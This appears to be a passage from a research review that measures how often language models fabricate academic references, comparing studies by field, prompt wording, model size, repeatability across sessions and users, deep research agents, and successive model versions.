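Fabrication rates differ widely between fields. In Naser's audit they were 26.6% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. These figures have the same problems as his totals, though the problems affect all four fields. Naser's explanation is that AI research is freely available in preprints and blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so their work appears less often online. The AI papers would then appear more often in a model's training data, and repetition makes a reference easier to reproduce.

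Xu and colleagues found an even wider range within computer science, from 28.8% for computation and language to 80.2% for digital libraries. A model with a low average could still have a high rate in some fields. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 2.6% invalid references in computer vision but 52.5% in a miscellaneous computer science category. Claude Sonnet 4 had 21.8% overall but 97.2% in digital libraries.

Some of these differences may come from the example papers in the prompts. Grok 4 Fast gave no valid references in artificial intelligence because it mostly combined pieces of the examples. In networking, the most common valid reference was an obscure paper on green traffic engineering for satellites. Models are unlikely to recall that paper so often unprompted, so it may well be the example itself. If a field's example was new or little known, the models had to find references related to an unfamiliar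 paper, which would raise the field's fabrication rate.

Zhao and colleagues found no clear advantage for computer science. They asked four models for evidence on 144 questions, 24 in each of six subject groups. They confirmed 13.2% of the references in software engineering and computer science, compared with 12.0% overall and 18.7% in social science, the highest of the six. Because each group had so few questions, they treat these differences as descriptive only.

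Which of two models fabricates more references can depend on the topic. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three chatbots on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They used the ordinary web versions on March 10, 2026, with search disabled, and two specialists checked the 300 references without knowing which model had written them. Overall, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references, DeepSeek-V3 8% and Grok-4 50%. But on dangerously high pressure in the skull, all ten of Grok-4's references were accurate, while GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of its ten. On bleeding around the brain, Grok-4 fabricated nine and GPT-5.3 three. Ten references are too few to establish a model's rate on a topic, but these results show that someone who tried only one topic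 could pick the model that fabricates more overall.

### Requests for recent work

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on recency, because they kept the questions the same and changed only the instructions. The baseline prompt asked for a paragraph with five references. The second version added a range of publication years, typically five years long and always ending in 2025. The third asked for a literature survey with eight references, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to documents from its training. The fifth combined all three changes. The table shows the percentage of references that the checking program confirmed.

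| Instruction | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Recent years only | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Survey | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| No claim of access | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| All three | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Restricting the years cut the share of references that were confirmed by more than two thirds for every model, although at most 2.6% of the references had a year outside the range. A language model can write "2023" in the year field more easily than it can recall a paper from that year. A program that checked only the format and the dates would have passed nearly all of these references.

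References outside these low percentages weren't necessarily invented, because the program left 36% to 61% of all references unresolved, depending on the model and instruction. Zhao and colleagues allocated the unresolved references in the proportions they had found when checking by hand, and estimated that 33% to 75% of all references were fabricated and 6% to 52% were real. The instructions still had effects in the same direction.

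Naser found the same pattern in all ten models he tested. Asking for recent advances instead of important papers raised the fabrication rate by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5 mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout). The wording "important and influential" also steers the model toward famous papers, so part of the increase may come from how famous the papers are rather than how recent. This hardly matters to someone who wants the latest research, since very recent papers have had little time to become famous.

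Xu and colleagues also found that 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. A reference with a recent date therefore deserves more suspicion. But the models chose these years themselves, including for papers they invented, so the result doesn't establish that asking for papers from 2025 produces 98.8% fabrications. The rate could still be high, because most of the models were released before or during 2025 and could have seen few papers from that year.

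In the 2023 test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, ChatGPT fabricated about the same share of references in papers on "recent advances" (34%) as in papers on prevention (36%). The prompt did not limit publication years, so ChatGPT could cite older work even when writing about recent advances.

### Demands on number and form

Strict citation requirements may lead a model to invent references once it runs out of real ones. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, which is consistent with this explanation. With an average of nine documents per system, the test can suggest the direction of the effect but not reliably measure its size.

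The larger tests do not show that asking for more references is harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30. When Zhao and colleagues moved from asking for five references to asking for a survey with eight, the confirmed share rose for Claude Sonnet, fell for the two small models, and showed no clear change for GPT-4o. A survey also allows a wider choice of papers, which could help a model with many real references to draw on, while a model with few may invent the extra three. None of these comparisons includes the most useful alternative, a prompt that lets the model stop when it has no more references it can give with high confidence.

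Telling a model not to fabricate references is not enough to prevent it. In the free-recall prompt, Naser told the model to cite only papers it was confident exist, but also asked for at least eight. Seifi and Seyfi told their chatbots not to fabricate, but also demanded exactly ten references from 2020 or later. Both studies still found many fabrications. The warnings may have helped somewhat, since neither study tested the same prompts without them. When a model could not meet both demands, it often met the one about quantity.

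The fabrication rate also depends on how specific the references are, because a vague reference can hardly be false. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared the models' advice about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Of the 40 citations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 only mentioned a guideline in general terms, and none was a fabrication. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 citations (33%), but 20 of the 39 were also vague mentions of guidelines. Of the 19 that named a particular work and so could be looked up, 13 (68%) were fabricated.

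### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same developer. Topaz and colleagues found that the smallest model had the lowest share of verifiable references at every developer with models of different sizes. The share was 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. Naser found the same pattern in two pairs of models. Llama 4 Scout had 49.4% unmatched references and the larger Maverick had 33.5%, while GPT-5 nano had 23.3% and GPT-5 mini had 11.4%. At his more lenient cutoff, both differences are smaller, but the larger models still do better. The GPT-5 pair is weak evidence because both models gave so few references beyond those they probably copied from the supplied lists.

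Larger models may fabricate fewer references because they have more capacity to store titles and names. But developers often change the training data and methods along with the size, and no audit isolates the effect of size. Size also cannot predict fabrication rates across companies. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, did worse than several models whose developers do not publish a size.

Model size may also explain why proprietary models appear to do better than open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. At baseline, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 22.9 percentage points more references from their two proprietary models than from their open ones. But the open models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of size from that of openness. The advantage mostly disappears in comparisons that include larger open models.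 Naser's five open models averaged 41.3% and his five closed ones 42.3%. In the biomedical audit, the open model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated references 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models, although OpenAI's two open models did so 78.6% and 89.2% of the time.

The same model can also do better when it reasons for longer. Mobini and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at low and high reasoning effort on the same 1,000 papers. The share of verified references rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the share that the program could not resolve fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The rest were possible matches. The verified share rose in every field they show, by between 1.8 and 12.0 points, but the differences between fields were larger, with averages at low effort ranging from 53.3% to 85.6%. The model could not search, so the gain must come from better use of what it had already learned, perhaps by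 replacing doubtful papers with ones it recalled more firmly.

A low fabrication rate can also come from citing only famous work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o wrote 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. In Naser's audit, the median real reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. The GPT-5 models had the lowest fabrication rates and cited the most famous papers. A researcher who already knows the classics could learn less from such a list than from one with a few more errors but less familiar papers.

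### Whether the request causes the fabrication

Naser argues that models fabricate references because prompts induce them to, not because they have an intrinsic tendency to do so. As evidence, he cites a control condition in which ten models explained the same topics in 3,030 replies and gave no formal references. He describes this as how models behave when nobody asks them for references.

The prompts in his appendix show a different experiment. The control instructions tell the model, "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question itself repeats the ban. The result therefore shows only that the models followed the instructions, not how often they would give references without being asked. The study also counted a reference only if it had at least two of three features: a recognisable author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and either a DOI or volume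 and page numbers. A remark such as "Smith (2019) showed this" would not have counted, even if Smith's paper did not exist.

A proper control would ask for an explanation of the topic without mentioning references. Researchers could then count how many replies include references anyway and how many of those references are fabricated. Even if no replies included any, that would not prove the request is the whole cause of fabrication, because the request would not explain why some of the references given are false. Fabrication rates differed several-fold between models that received identical requests, and those differences must come from the models.

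Prompt wording still has a large effect, as the results on recent years show. Davis and Mahmoud come closer to testing free choice about citations, because some of their prompts set no citation requirements. Those prompts led more often to unsupported claims about concepts than to fabricated references. Dropping the demand for references may replace one kind of error with another that is harder to catch, because an unsupported claim gives the reader no title to look up.

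## What happens when the same request is repeated

Most tests of chatbot references send each prompt only once. In *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026) asked ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for five references on each of ten questions about root canal treatment, with each question worded three ways. Every field was correct in 79.3% of Claude's references and 25.3% of ChatGPT's, and each model fabricated only one of its 150 references. The researchers took one answer per prompt because that is how most people use a chatbot, so their results can't show whether repeating a prompt would produce the same references.

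Few studies have repeated their requests. In some, the same team asked again on another day. In others, several people asked from their own accounts, and in still others, a program sent the same prompt many times.

### The same question on three days

Pastucha and colleagues began with 25 published guidelines in ear, nose and throat medicine, each with at least 100 citations. They expected chatbots' training data to cover these papers well because books and websites often reproduce guidelines. For each topic, they asked for only the bibliographic details of scientific papers on guidelines. They tested ChatGPT-4.0, ChatGPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then retested ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The 450 requests produced 1,947 references, about four per reply.

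For each of the 25 topics, the researchers checked whether the reply included the core paper, the guideline that had supplied the topic. In a single session, the ChatGPT configurations returned it correctly for 16% to 72% of topics and the Gemini configurations for 20% to 48%. The ChatGPT configurations returned it in all three daily sessions for only 8% to 20% of topics, and the Gemini configurations for 4% to 16%.

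ChatGPT-4.1 with web search was the study's most accurate configuration. Of all the references it gave, 51% were accurate, and it returned the core paper correctly in 44 of 75 replies (58.7%). The 58.7% figure is the one to compare with the three-day results, because both concern the core papers.

If ChatGPT-4.1 with search had a 58.7% chance of returning the core paper each day, regardless of the topic or its previous answers, it would succeed on all three days for 0.587³ = 20% of topics. No configuration actually did better than 20%. If it had reliably known some guidelines and not others, it would have succeeded on the same topics each day, and the three-day figure could have been close to 58.7%. Instead, success on one day apparently did little to predict success on the next. With 25 topics, though, luck alone could easily shift the three-day figure by two topics in either direction.

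The same counts limit how high kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, can be for this configuration. The most consistent way to spread 44 successes, with no more than five topics right on all three days, is five topics with three successes, fourteen with two, one with one and five with none. Pairs of sessions would then agree 60% of the time, compared with 51.5% expected by chance, so

κ = (0.600 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.18.

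The most accurate configuration therefore had at best "slight" agreement from day to day, although the highest of the six kappas was 0.32.

Chatbots are more consistent at some other tasks. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* also compared three sessions and reported kappas from 0.81 to 1.00. The models in that study read a summary of a dental case and chose from a short, fixed set of categories, which a request for references doesn't provide.

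A missing core paper isn't necessarily a mistake. Medical societies revise their guidelines, and a chatbot that returned a newer version or another society's guideline on the same subject would have answered the question reasonably well. The 4% to 20% range measures only how reliably one particular paper came back. Pastucha and colleagues did not report how much the full lists overlapped.

Their results also show that a single day's test can be misleading. In one session, one ChatGPT configuration returned the correct core paper for 72% of topics. No configuration averaged more than 58.7% over the three days, so that session was at least 13 percentage points above the configuration's own average. A team that had tested only on that day would have published 72%.

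Only one of the six configurations, ChatGPT-4.0, made significantly fewer errors on topics whose core paper had more citations, so the results only partly support the link between higher citation counts and fewer errors reported in the study's abstract. ChatGPT-4.0 was the oldest version of ChatGPT in the test. Niimi found a much stronger correlation for GPT-4.1, but the two findings are compatible because the studies used different methods. Niimi compared each reference with the citation count of the paper it described, while Pastucha and colleagues compared all the references in a reply with the citation count of the core paper. They also left out papers with fewer than 100 citations, where Niimi found the weakest recall.

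### The same question from different people

In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who ask a chatbot the same question are shown the same literature. In August and September 2024, thirteen health sciences librarians in Massachusetts sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, the search-based assistant Perplexity, and OpenEvidence, a medical tool for clinicians. One prompt asked for articles on "teach-back", a method in which patients repeat instructions in their own words before they leave hospital. The other asked about low-bacteria diets and their effect on sepsis or length of stay. After each prompt, the librarians asked three more times for "additional" articles, except in OpenEvidence, whose free version allowed only two follow-ups.

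To measure how often different people received the same real references, Ettien and colleagues calculated

consistency = 100 × V / (R × m).

Here R is the number of distinct real references that a tool gave, m is the number of users, and V is the sum of the number of users who received each of those references. Suppose six users receive ten distinct real references between them. All six users receive one of the references, two users receive another, and only one user receives each of the other eight. Then V = 6 + 2 + 8 = 16, and the score is 100 × 16 / (10 × 6), or about 27.

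A score of 100 means that every user saw every reference. The lowest possible score is 100/m, where m is the number of users, because at least one user saw each reference on the list. This minimum is about 17 for six users and 25 for four, so a tool tested by fewer people has a higher minimum score.

We can remove the effect of group size by taking a real reference that one user received and calculating what share of the other users also received it. For a reference seen by v of m users, this share is (v − 1)/(m − 1). In the example above, the average is 12%, although the consistency score is 27. The table gives the published scores and approximate values for this share, calculated from the number of users in the August session. Group sizes sometimes differed in September, so the last column is only a rough guide.

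| Tool | Users in August | Lowest possible score | Published score | Share of other users who got the same reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 6 | 17 | 87 | 84% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 17 | 63 | 56% |
| Claude | 4 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| Copilot | 7 | 14 | 32 | 21% |
| Gemini | 5 | 20 | 24 | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 6 | 17 | 21 | 5% |

ChatGPT would score 17 even if users shared none of their real references, so its score of 21 doesn't mean that they shared about a fifth of them. Claude's 50 also looks less impressive given its minimum of 25. Adjusting for these minimums leaves the order of the tools almost the same, except that Gemini and ChatGPT are now tied.

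Even these low figures may overstate how repeatable the references are. Each librarian's results combine up to four replies per prompt, which gives a reference several chances to appear. Two people who each asked only once would probably have seen less overlap in their references. The figures also leave out fabricated references, which made up most of what ChatGPT and Gemini returned.

OpenEvidence did best partly because it returned so few different articles. All five users received the same six articles for the question about diets. Its score for teach-back was 73. Ettien and colleagues suggest that it may search existing medical collections instead of generating references from memory, though the company has not disclosed its sources.

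The scores do not show how much one fixed model varies, because the librarians did not all use the same one. Of the seven who tested ChatGPT, three named GPT-4o mini, while the others wrote "auto" or "free" or gave no version. One Claude user had a paid account, and Copilot users chose different conversation styles. Some librarians missed the August session and sent their prompts the following week. Stored information from earlier chats could also have affected the replies. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from differences in versions or settings, but the study doesn't show how much.

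This mixture is realistic for two colleagues comparing notes, since each would use whatever version their account offered. But all the models in the test are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how consistent the same products are today.

For comparison, Ettien and colleagues ran one simple PubMed search on each of the two topics. They did not repeat the searches, since the same search with the same end date returns the same articles for everyone. The searches found 134 articles, of which 41 were relevant. Perplexity gave 42 relevant works after 44 prompts from several people, and these were almost all the real works it gave.

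### Real references come back more often than fabricated ones

If a chatbot replaces one real paper with another, the reader still has a real paper to read. The table uses the librarians' results to compare how often real and fabricated references came back. For each group, it divides the total number of appearances, whether to the same user or different ones, by the number of distinct references.

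| Tool | Real: appearances | Real: distinct | Average | Fabricated: appearances | Fabricated: distinct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52 | 29 | 1.8 | 125 | 125 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 56 | 25 | 2.2 | 97 | 63 | 1.5 |
| Copilot | 118 | 27 | 4.4 | 84 | 72 | 1.2 |
| Claude | 101 | 47 | 2.1 | 37 | 31 | 1.2 |
| Perplexity | 324 | 43 | 7.5 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

All five tools repeated real references more often than fabricated ones. ChatGPT fabricated 125 references and never repeated one, but Gemini's 97 fabricated references included only 63 different ones, and Perplexity gave three fabricated references a total of ten times. Ettien and colleagues report that these repeats usually occurred within one person's conversation and only rarely across different people's.

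The fabrication rate also depends on whether repeated references are counted. Copilot fabricated 42% of all the references it returned, but 73% of the distinct ones. For ChatGPT, the two rates were about 71% and 81%. The study's abstract uses ChatGPT's higher rate, which describes the distinct references that the whole group collected. The rate in a single reply to one user would be closer to the lower figure.

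The topics explain part of the difference. There are a limited number of papers on teach-back at discharge, so a tool that keeps naming real ones must eventually repeat some, while a tool that invents titles can keep producing new ones.

Xu and colleagues made the same comparison on a much larger scale. For every combination of model, field, list length and search setting, their program collected up to 120 references from repeated runs, in twelve lists of 10, six of 20 or four of 30. It then calculated the stability score separately for valid and fabricated references. The score is 1 minus the ratio of distinct titles to all references, so it is below 1 even when the lists are identical.

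| Model | Stability, valid | Stability, fabricated | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 | 0.18 | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.07 | 59.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 50.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.47 | 0.10 | 45.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.38 | 0.04 | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 94.9% |
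| Kimi K2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 41.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 0.32 | 0.03 | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 78.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 87.5% |

A stability of s means that each distinct title appeared about 1/(1 − s) times. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a valid title appeared about 2.4 times and a fabricated one about 1.3 times. GPT-5 repeated valid titles about twice on average but almost never repeated a fabricated one. Each title had between four and twelve chances to appear, so even the models that recalled real papers most consistently did not come close to returning the same list every time.

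Phi-4 produced roughly 100 fabricated references in each setting, and on average fewer than one of them repeated an earlier title. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated about 17 per setting, but around four were repeats. Some of the references counted as fabricated may be real papers whose titles DeepSeek consistently got wrong, since the checker looked only at titles. The amount of repetition also varied greatly between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 around DeepSeek's average of 0.23.

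Models that fabricate less tend to recall real papers more consistently, as one would expect if both depend on how well the model learned the literature. But there are exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fabricated more references than Kimi K2 but repeated its valid ones far more often. A low fabrication rate is therefore not enough to predict that a model will give the same real papers again.

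The stability scores for valid references may be too high, because a model could copy the example paper from the prompt into its list. This would matter most for models that gave few valid references. Phi-4 gave about 15 per setting. If four of those were the example paper and the other 11 were all different, its stability would be 1 − 12/15 = 0.20, almost exactly its published score. The formula also counts a title that appears twice in one list as a repeat, so it doesn't measure only repetition between runs.

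How often models gave the same paper varied by field. The 13 models together received about 570 requests per field. In computer graphics, the 2020 paper on NeRF, a method for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, appeared 352 times. In databases, the most frequent valid reference appeared only 71 times. It was a paper on MapReduce, Google's system for processing data on many computers. Xu and colleagues conclude that models repeatedly recall works that are prominent in their training data and invent the rest more arbitrarily, as one would expect from the sampling process.

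When readers repeat a request, a chatbot is therefore more likely to give again the references they probably know already than the less familiar ones, which are often the reason for asking.

### Research agents and web pages

Deep research agents, which search for many minutes and then write a long report with links to their sources, can vary even more than ordinary chatbots because each search affects what the agent reads and searches for next. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times on April 27, 2026. A typical report had about 5,300 words and cited 79 different web addresses.

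The median overlap between two reports' sources was just over 0.01 on the Jaccard index. At that level, two lists of 79 addresses would share about two. Ten such reports would together cite roughly 700 different addresses, and a reader of only one would have no sign of the other 600 or so.

The reports' content was more consistent than their sources. Pykälä and Kaski used language models to extract the names of organisations, products, hacking groups and other entities, and found a median overlap of 0.12, or about 35 shared names between two reports that each contain 162. Countries and hacking groups recurred most, while security products and techniques hardly recurred at all. There are far fewer well-known hacking groups than products. When the researchers counted only names that appeared with the same source in both reports, two typical reports shared four name-source pairs out of 678.

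The overlap of 0.01 counts only identical addresses, so two reports could still use the same evidence if they linked to different copies of a document or to separate articles about the same event. The experiment also covered only one agent and one question, and its results cannot separate changes in which pages the agent found from changes in which of those pages it cited. The overlap doesn't measure fabrication either, since the agent could cite different pages each time that are all real.

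Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, looked for the point at which such variation begins. Their agent repeated three operations: it wrote a search query, summarised the results, and reasoned about what it had learned. The researchers made one operation random at one step by raising its temperature to 0.5, and kept everything else deterministic. They then compared the sources that different runs cited. Their measure is

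1 − |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|),

averaged over pairs of runs, where A and B are the two sets of citations. For lists of equal length, this is the share of one list that is missing from the other.

| Operation made random | At step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Summarising the results | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

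Randomness had the largest effect in the first round of reasoning. Two runs shared about 45% of their citations when only that round was random, and about 66% when only the third was. An early difference can lead the agent to different pages, which then shape all its later searches.

Zhai and colleagues required the agent's summaries and reasoning to follow a fixed structure, and combined several candidate queries in the early steps. These changes reduced average variation across answers, findings and citations by 22%, and the agent's answers stayed about as accurate.

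Zhai and colleagues' agent was far more consistent than Google's, even with randomness at the first step, but the tests are too different to show that it is a better system. Their questions had definite answers, and a typical answer cited only six or seven sources. Google's agent had an open-ended question, for which thousands of pages might be suitable. A user who wants the same sources again would probably do better with a narrow question than a broad one.

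### Changes within one conversation

In *Citation Drift* (2025), Seetha Ram used the title phrase for references that change, disappear or turn out to be false as a conversation continues. Seetha Ram gave four Llama models 12 paragraphs based on 36 well-known papers, including those that introduced the language model BERT and the image-recognition network ResNet, and held a five-turn conversation with each model about each paragraph. Seetha Ram's later paper presents the same data as evidence that language models cannot reproduce their own scientific output.

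The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it never repeated a conversation. Both papers refer to 240 conversations, but 240 is the number of turns (4 models × 12 paragraphs × 5 turns). There were 48 conversations, each held once. The later paper defines drift as a change in response to "semantically equivalent prompts", but asking for a rewrite for a twelve-year-old is not equivalent to asking for a list of central references.

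Seetha Ram set the temperature to 0 and argues that drift must therefore come from something inside the models other than random sampling. But the input changed at every turn, so even a deterministic model could give different references.

The published numbers also contradict the formulas. Stability is the share of all references in two consecutive replies that appear in both, and the drift rate is the share that appear in only one. The two must therefore add up to 1, as an appendix to the first paper confirms, but they don't for any of the four models.

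| Model | Stability | Drift rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.481 | 0.197 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 0.000 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.232 |

The program may have recorded 0 for both measures when neither reply contained a reference it could recognise. The sums would then show how often there was anything to compare. For Llama 3.3 8B, that would be less than a quarter of the time, and its stability of zero would mostly reflect missing references, not changed ones. Whatever the reason, the table can't be used to rank the models by how consistently they cite. The papers also describe Maverick as eight times more stable than the 8B model, but the 8B model's stability is zero, and the ratio fits the 70B model.

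The fabrication rates in the same study, from 29.3% to 85.6%, need similar caution. Seetha Ram describes the check as a comparison with verified records for the 36 original papers, and lists live checking of DOIs as future work. If the program compared references with only those 36 records, it would have counted any other real paper as fabricated, including any real ones among the three additional papers requested in the last turn.

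*HalluHard* (2026), a test of false statements in conversations with several turns, counted how many incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared later in the same conversation. On research questions, GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (5.4%), and a version that reasons before answering repeated 21 of 223 (9.4%). More than 90% of the incorrect references did not return, though the repeats are consistent with the idea that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Without the same count for correct references, we can't tell whether incorrect references are repeated more or less often than correct ones.

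When the librarians in the study by Ettien and colleagues asked for "additional" articles, the tools often returned ones they had already given. The researchers found no significant difference between the numbers of new and repeated references in the follow-up replies, but there were so few replies that they could have missed a moderate difference. A user might take the repeats as a sign that there were no more articles on the topic, even while a colleague with the same question was receiving different papers.

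## Whether newer model versions produce better references

To compare two model versions fairly, researchers need to give both the same prompts and check their references in the same way. Otherwise, differences between the tests can easily hide differences between the models. GPT-4o mini, for example, fabricated 83.4% of its references in the biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues, 45.3% in Naser's audit, and 7.9% when McCavitt and colleagues asked it about hip fractures.

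*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) adapted the hip-fracture method for a newer model. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions about orthopaedic guidelines, and 195 of its 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated. That rate is slightly below McCavitt's 7.9%, but Bernstein and colleagues do not present the difference as progress, because the two studies differed in their prompts, guidelines, accounts and access to web search. ChatGPT-5 could also start a web search on its own, and nobody recorded when it did.

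Few studies have tested both an older and a newer version of the same model. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested 13 models from 13 companies, so their audit includes no such pairs.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The earliest large comparison is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, by Walters and Wilder. In the first week of April 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 essay questions, each in a new conversation. The table shows the share of references that each model fabricated.

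| Type of work | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |
| All | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |

Most of the improvement came from journal articles. References to book chapters did not improve, though there were only 33 of them. Among references to real works, 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, compared with 43% of GPT-3.5's. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's cited real works without substantive errors.

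The share of references that were fabricated fell by two thirds from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the number fell by only about 40%, because GPT-4 cited almost twice as many works. GPT-3.5 fabricated 121 references in its 42 papers, or 2.9 per paper, and GPT-4 fabricated 74, or 1.8 per paper.

Two years later, Linardon and colleagues measured a rate of 19.9% for GPT-4o. The difference between this rate and GPT-4's is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's models improved, because GPT-4o's reviews contained about 29 references each, compared with GPT-4's ten, and covered mental disorders instead of general essay topics.

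### Two pairs of small models

Naser compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, and Claude Haiku 3.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the references his program could not match to a real work, first at his main cutoff of 80 points and then at the more lenient 65.

| Model | References | Unmatched, cutoff 80 | Unmatched, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 3,542 (45.3%) | 1,305 (16.7%) |
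| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 406 (11.4%) | 331 (9.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,781 (48.8%) | 1,490 (19.2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 3,885 (56.8%) | 1,559 (22.8%) |

Naser concludes that a newer version does not guarantee better references. At the main cutoff, the rate fell by 34 percentage points from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini but rose by 8 points from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. At the lenient cutoff, these changes shrink to 7.4 and 3.6 points. Naser writes that the Haiku increase is not an effect of the threshold. The rate does rise at both cutoffs, but the size of the increase depends on which one is used.

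The share of unmatched references appears to have risen from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 mainly because the newer model named fewer real papers. It gave 1,015 fewer matched references and only 104 more unmatched ones.

The GPT result is harder to interpret because Naser's totals include references copied from the supplied lists. The improvement would disappear if both GPT models had copied the full 3,030, five from each list. GPT-4o mini would then have 4,794 free-recall references, 74% of them unmatched, and GPT-5 mini would have 525, 77% of them unmatched.

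This calculation can't be exactly right, because it leaves Haiku 4.5 with fewer free-recall references than unmatched ones. Some models must have given fewer than five papers per list or copied some in a form that the program failed to match. Still, the mix of tasks could explain much of the apparent gain. GPT-5 mini did give about a ninth as many unmatched references as GPT-4o mini in response to the same prompts, but it also gave about a quarter fewer real ones.

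Naser offers three possible reasons for the Haiku result and says that his data cannot decide between them:

- Anthropic may have trained Haiku 4.5 to be more careful about factual claims in a way that did not carry over to references.
- The training data may have included less bibliographic information. Haiku 4.5 cited an unusually large share of papers from one publisher, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which would fit a narrower range of data.
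- Anthropic may not have tested references during development, so nobody noticed the decline.

The last of these would explain why the problem remained but not what caused it. The first fits poorly with the biomedical audit, where Haiku 4.5's caution did extend to references, and it declined 14.9% of requests because it could not supply reliable details. Naser's free-recall prompt asked for at least eight papers, which may have discouraged the model from declining.

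### Three years of models in one audit

The biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues covers three years of releases, from GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, using the same passages and checking method for every model. The table shows OpenAI's main models and all of the Anthropic models in the audit. The last column gives the share of verifiable references (real papers with a working identifier) that had a correct author list.

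| Model | Released | Verifiable | Fabricated | Declined | Authors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 24.2% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 44.1% | 38.1% | 0.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 52.3% | 36.4% | 0.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 75.8% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 35.4% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
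| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 76.6% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 28.7% |
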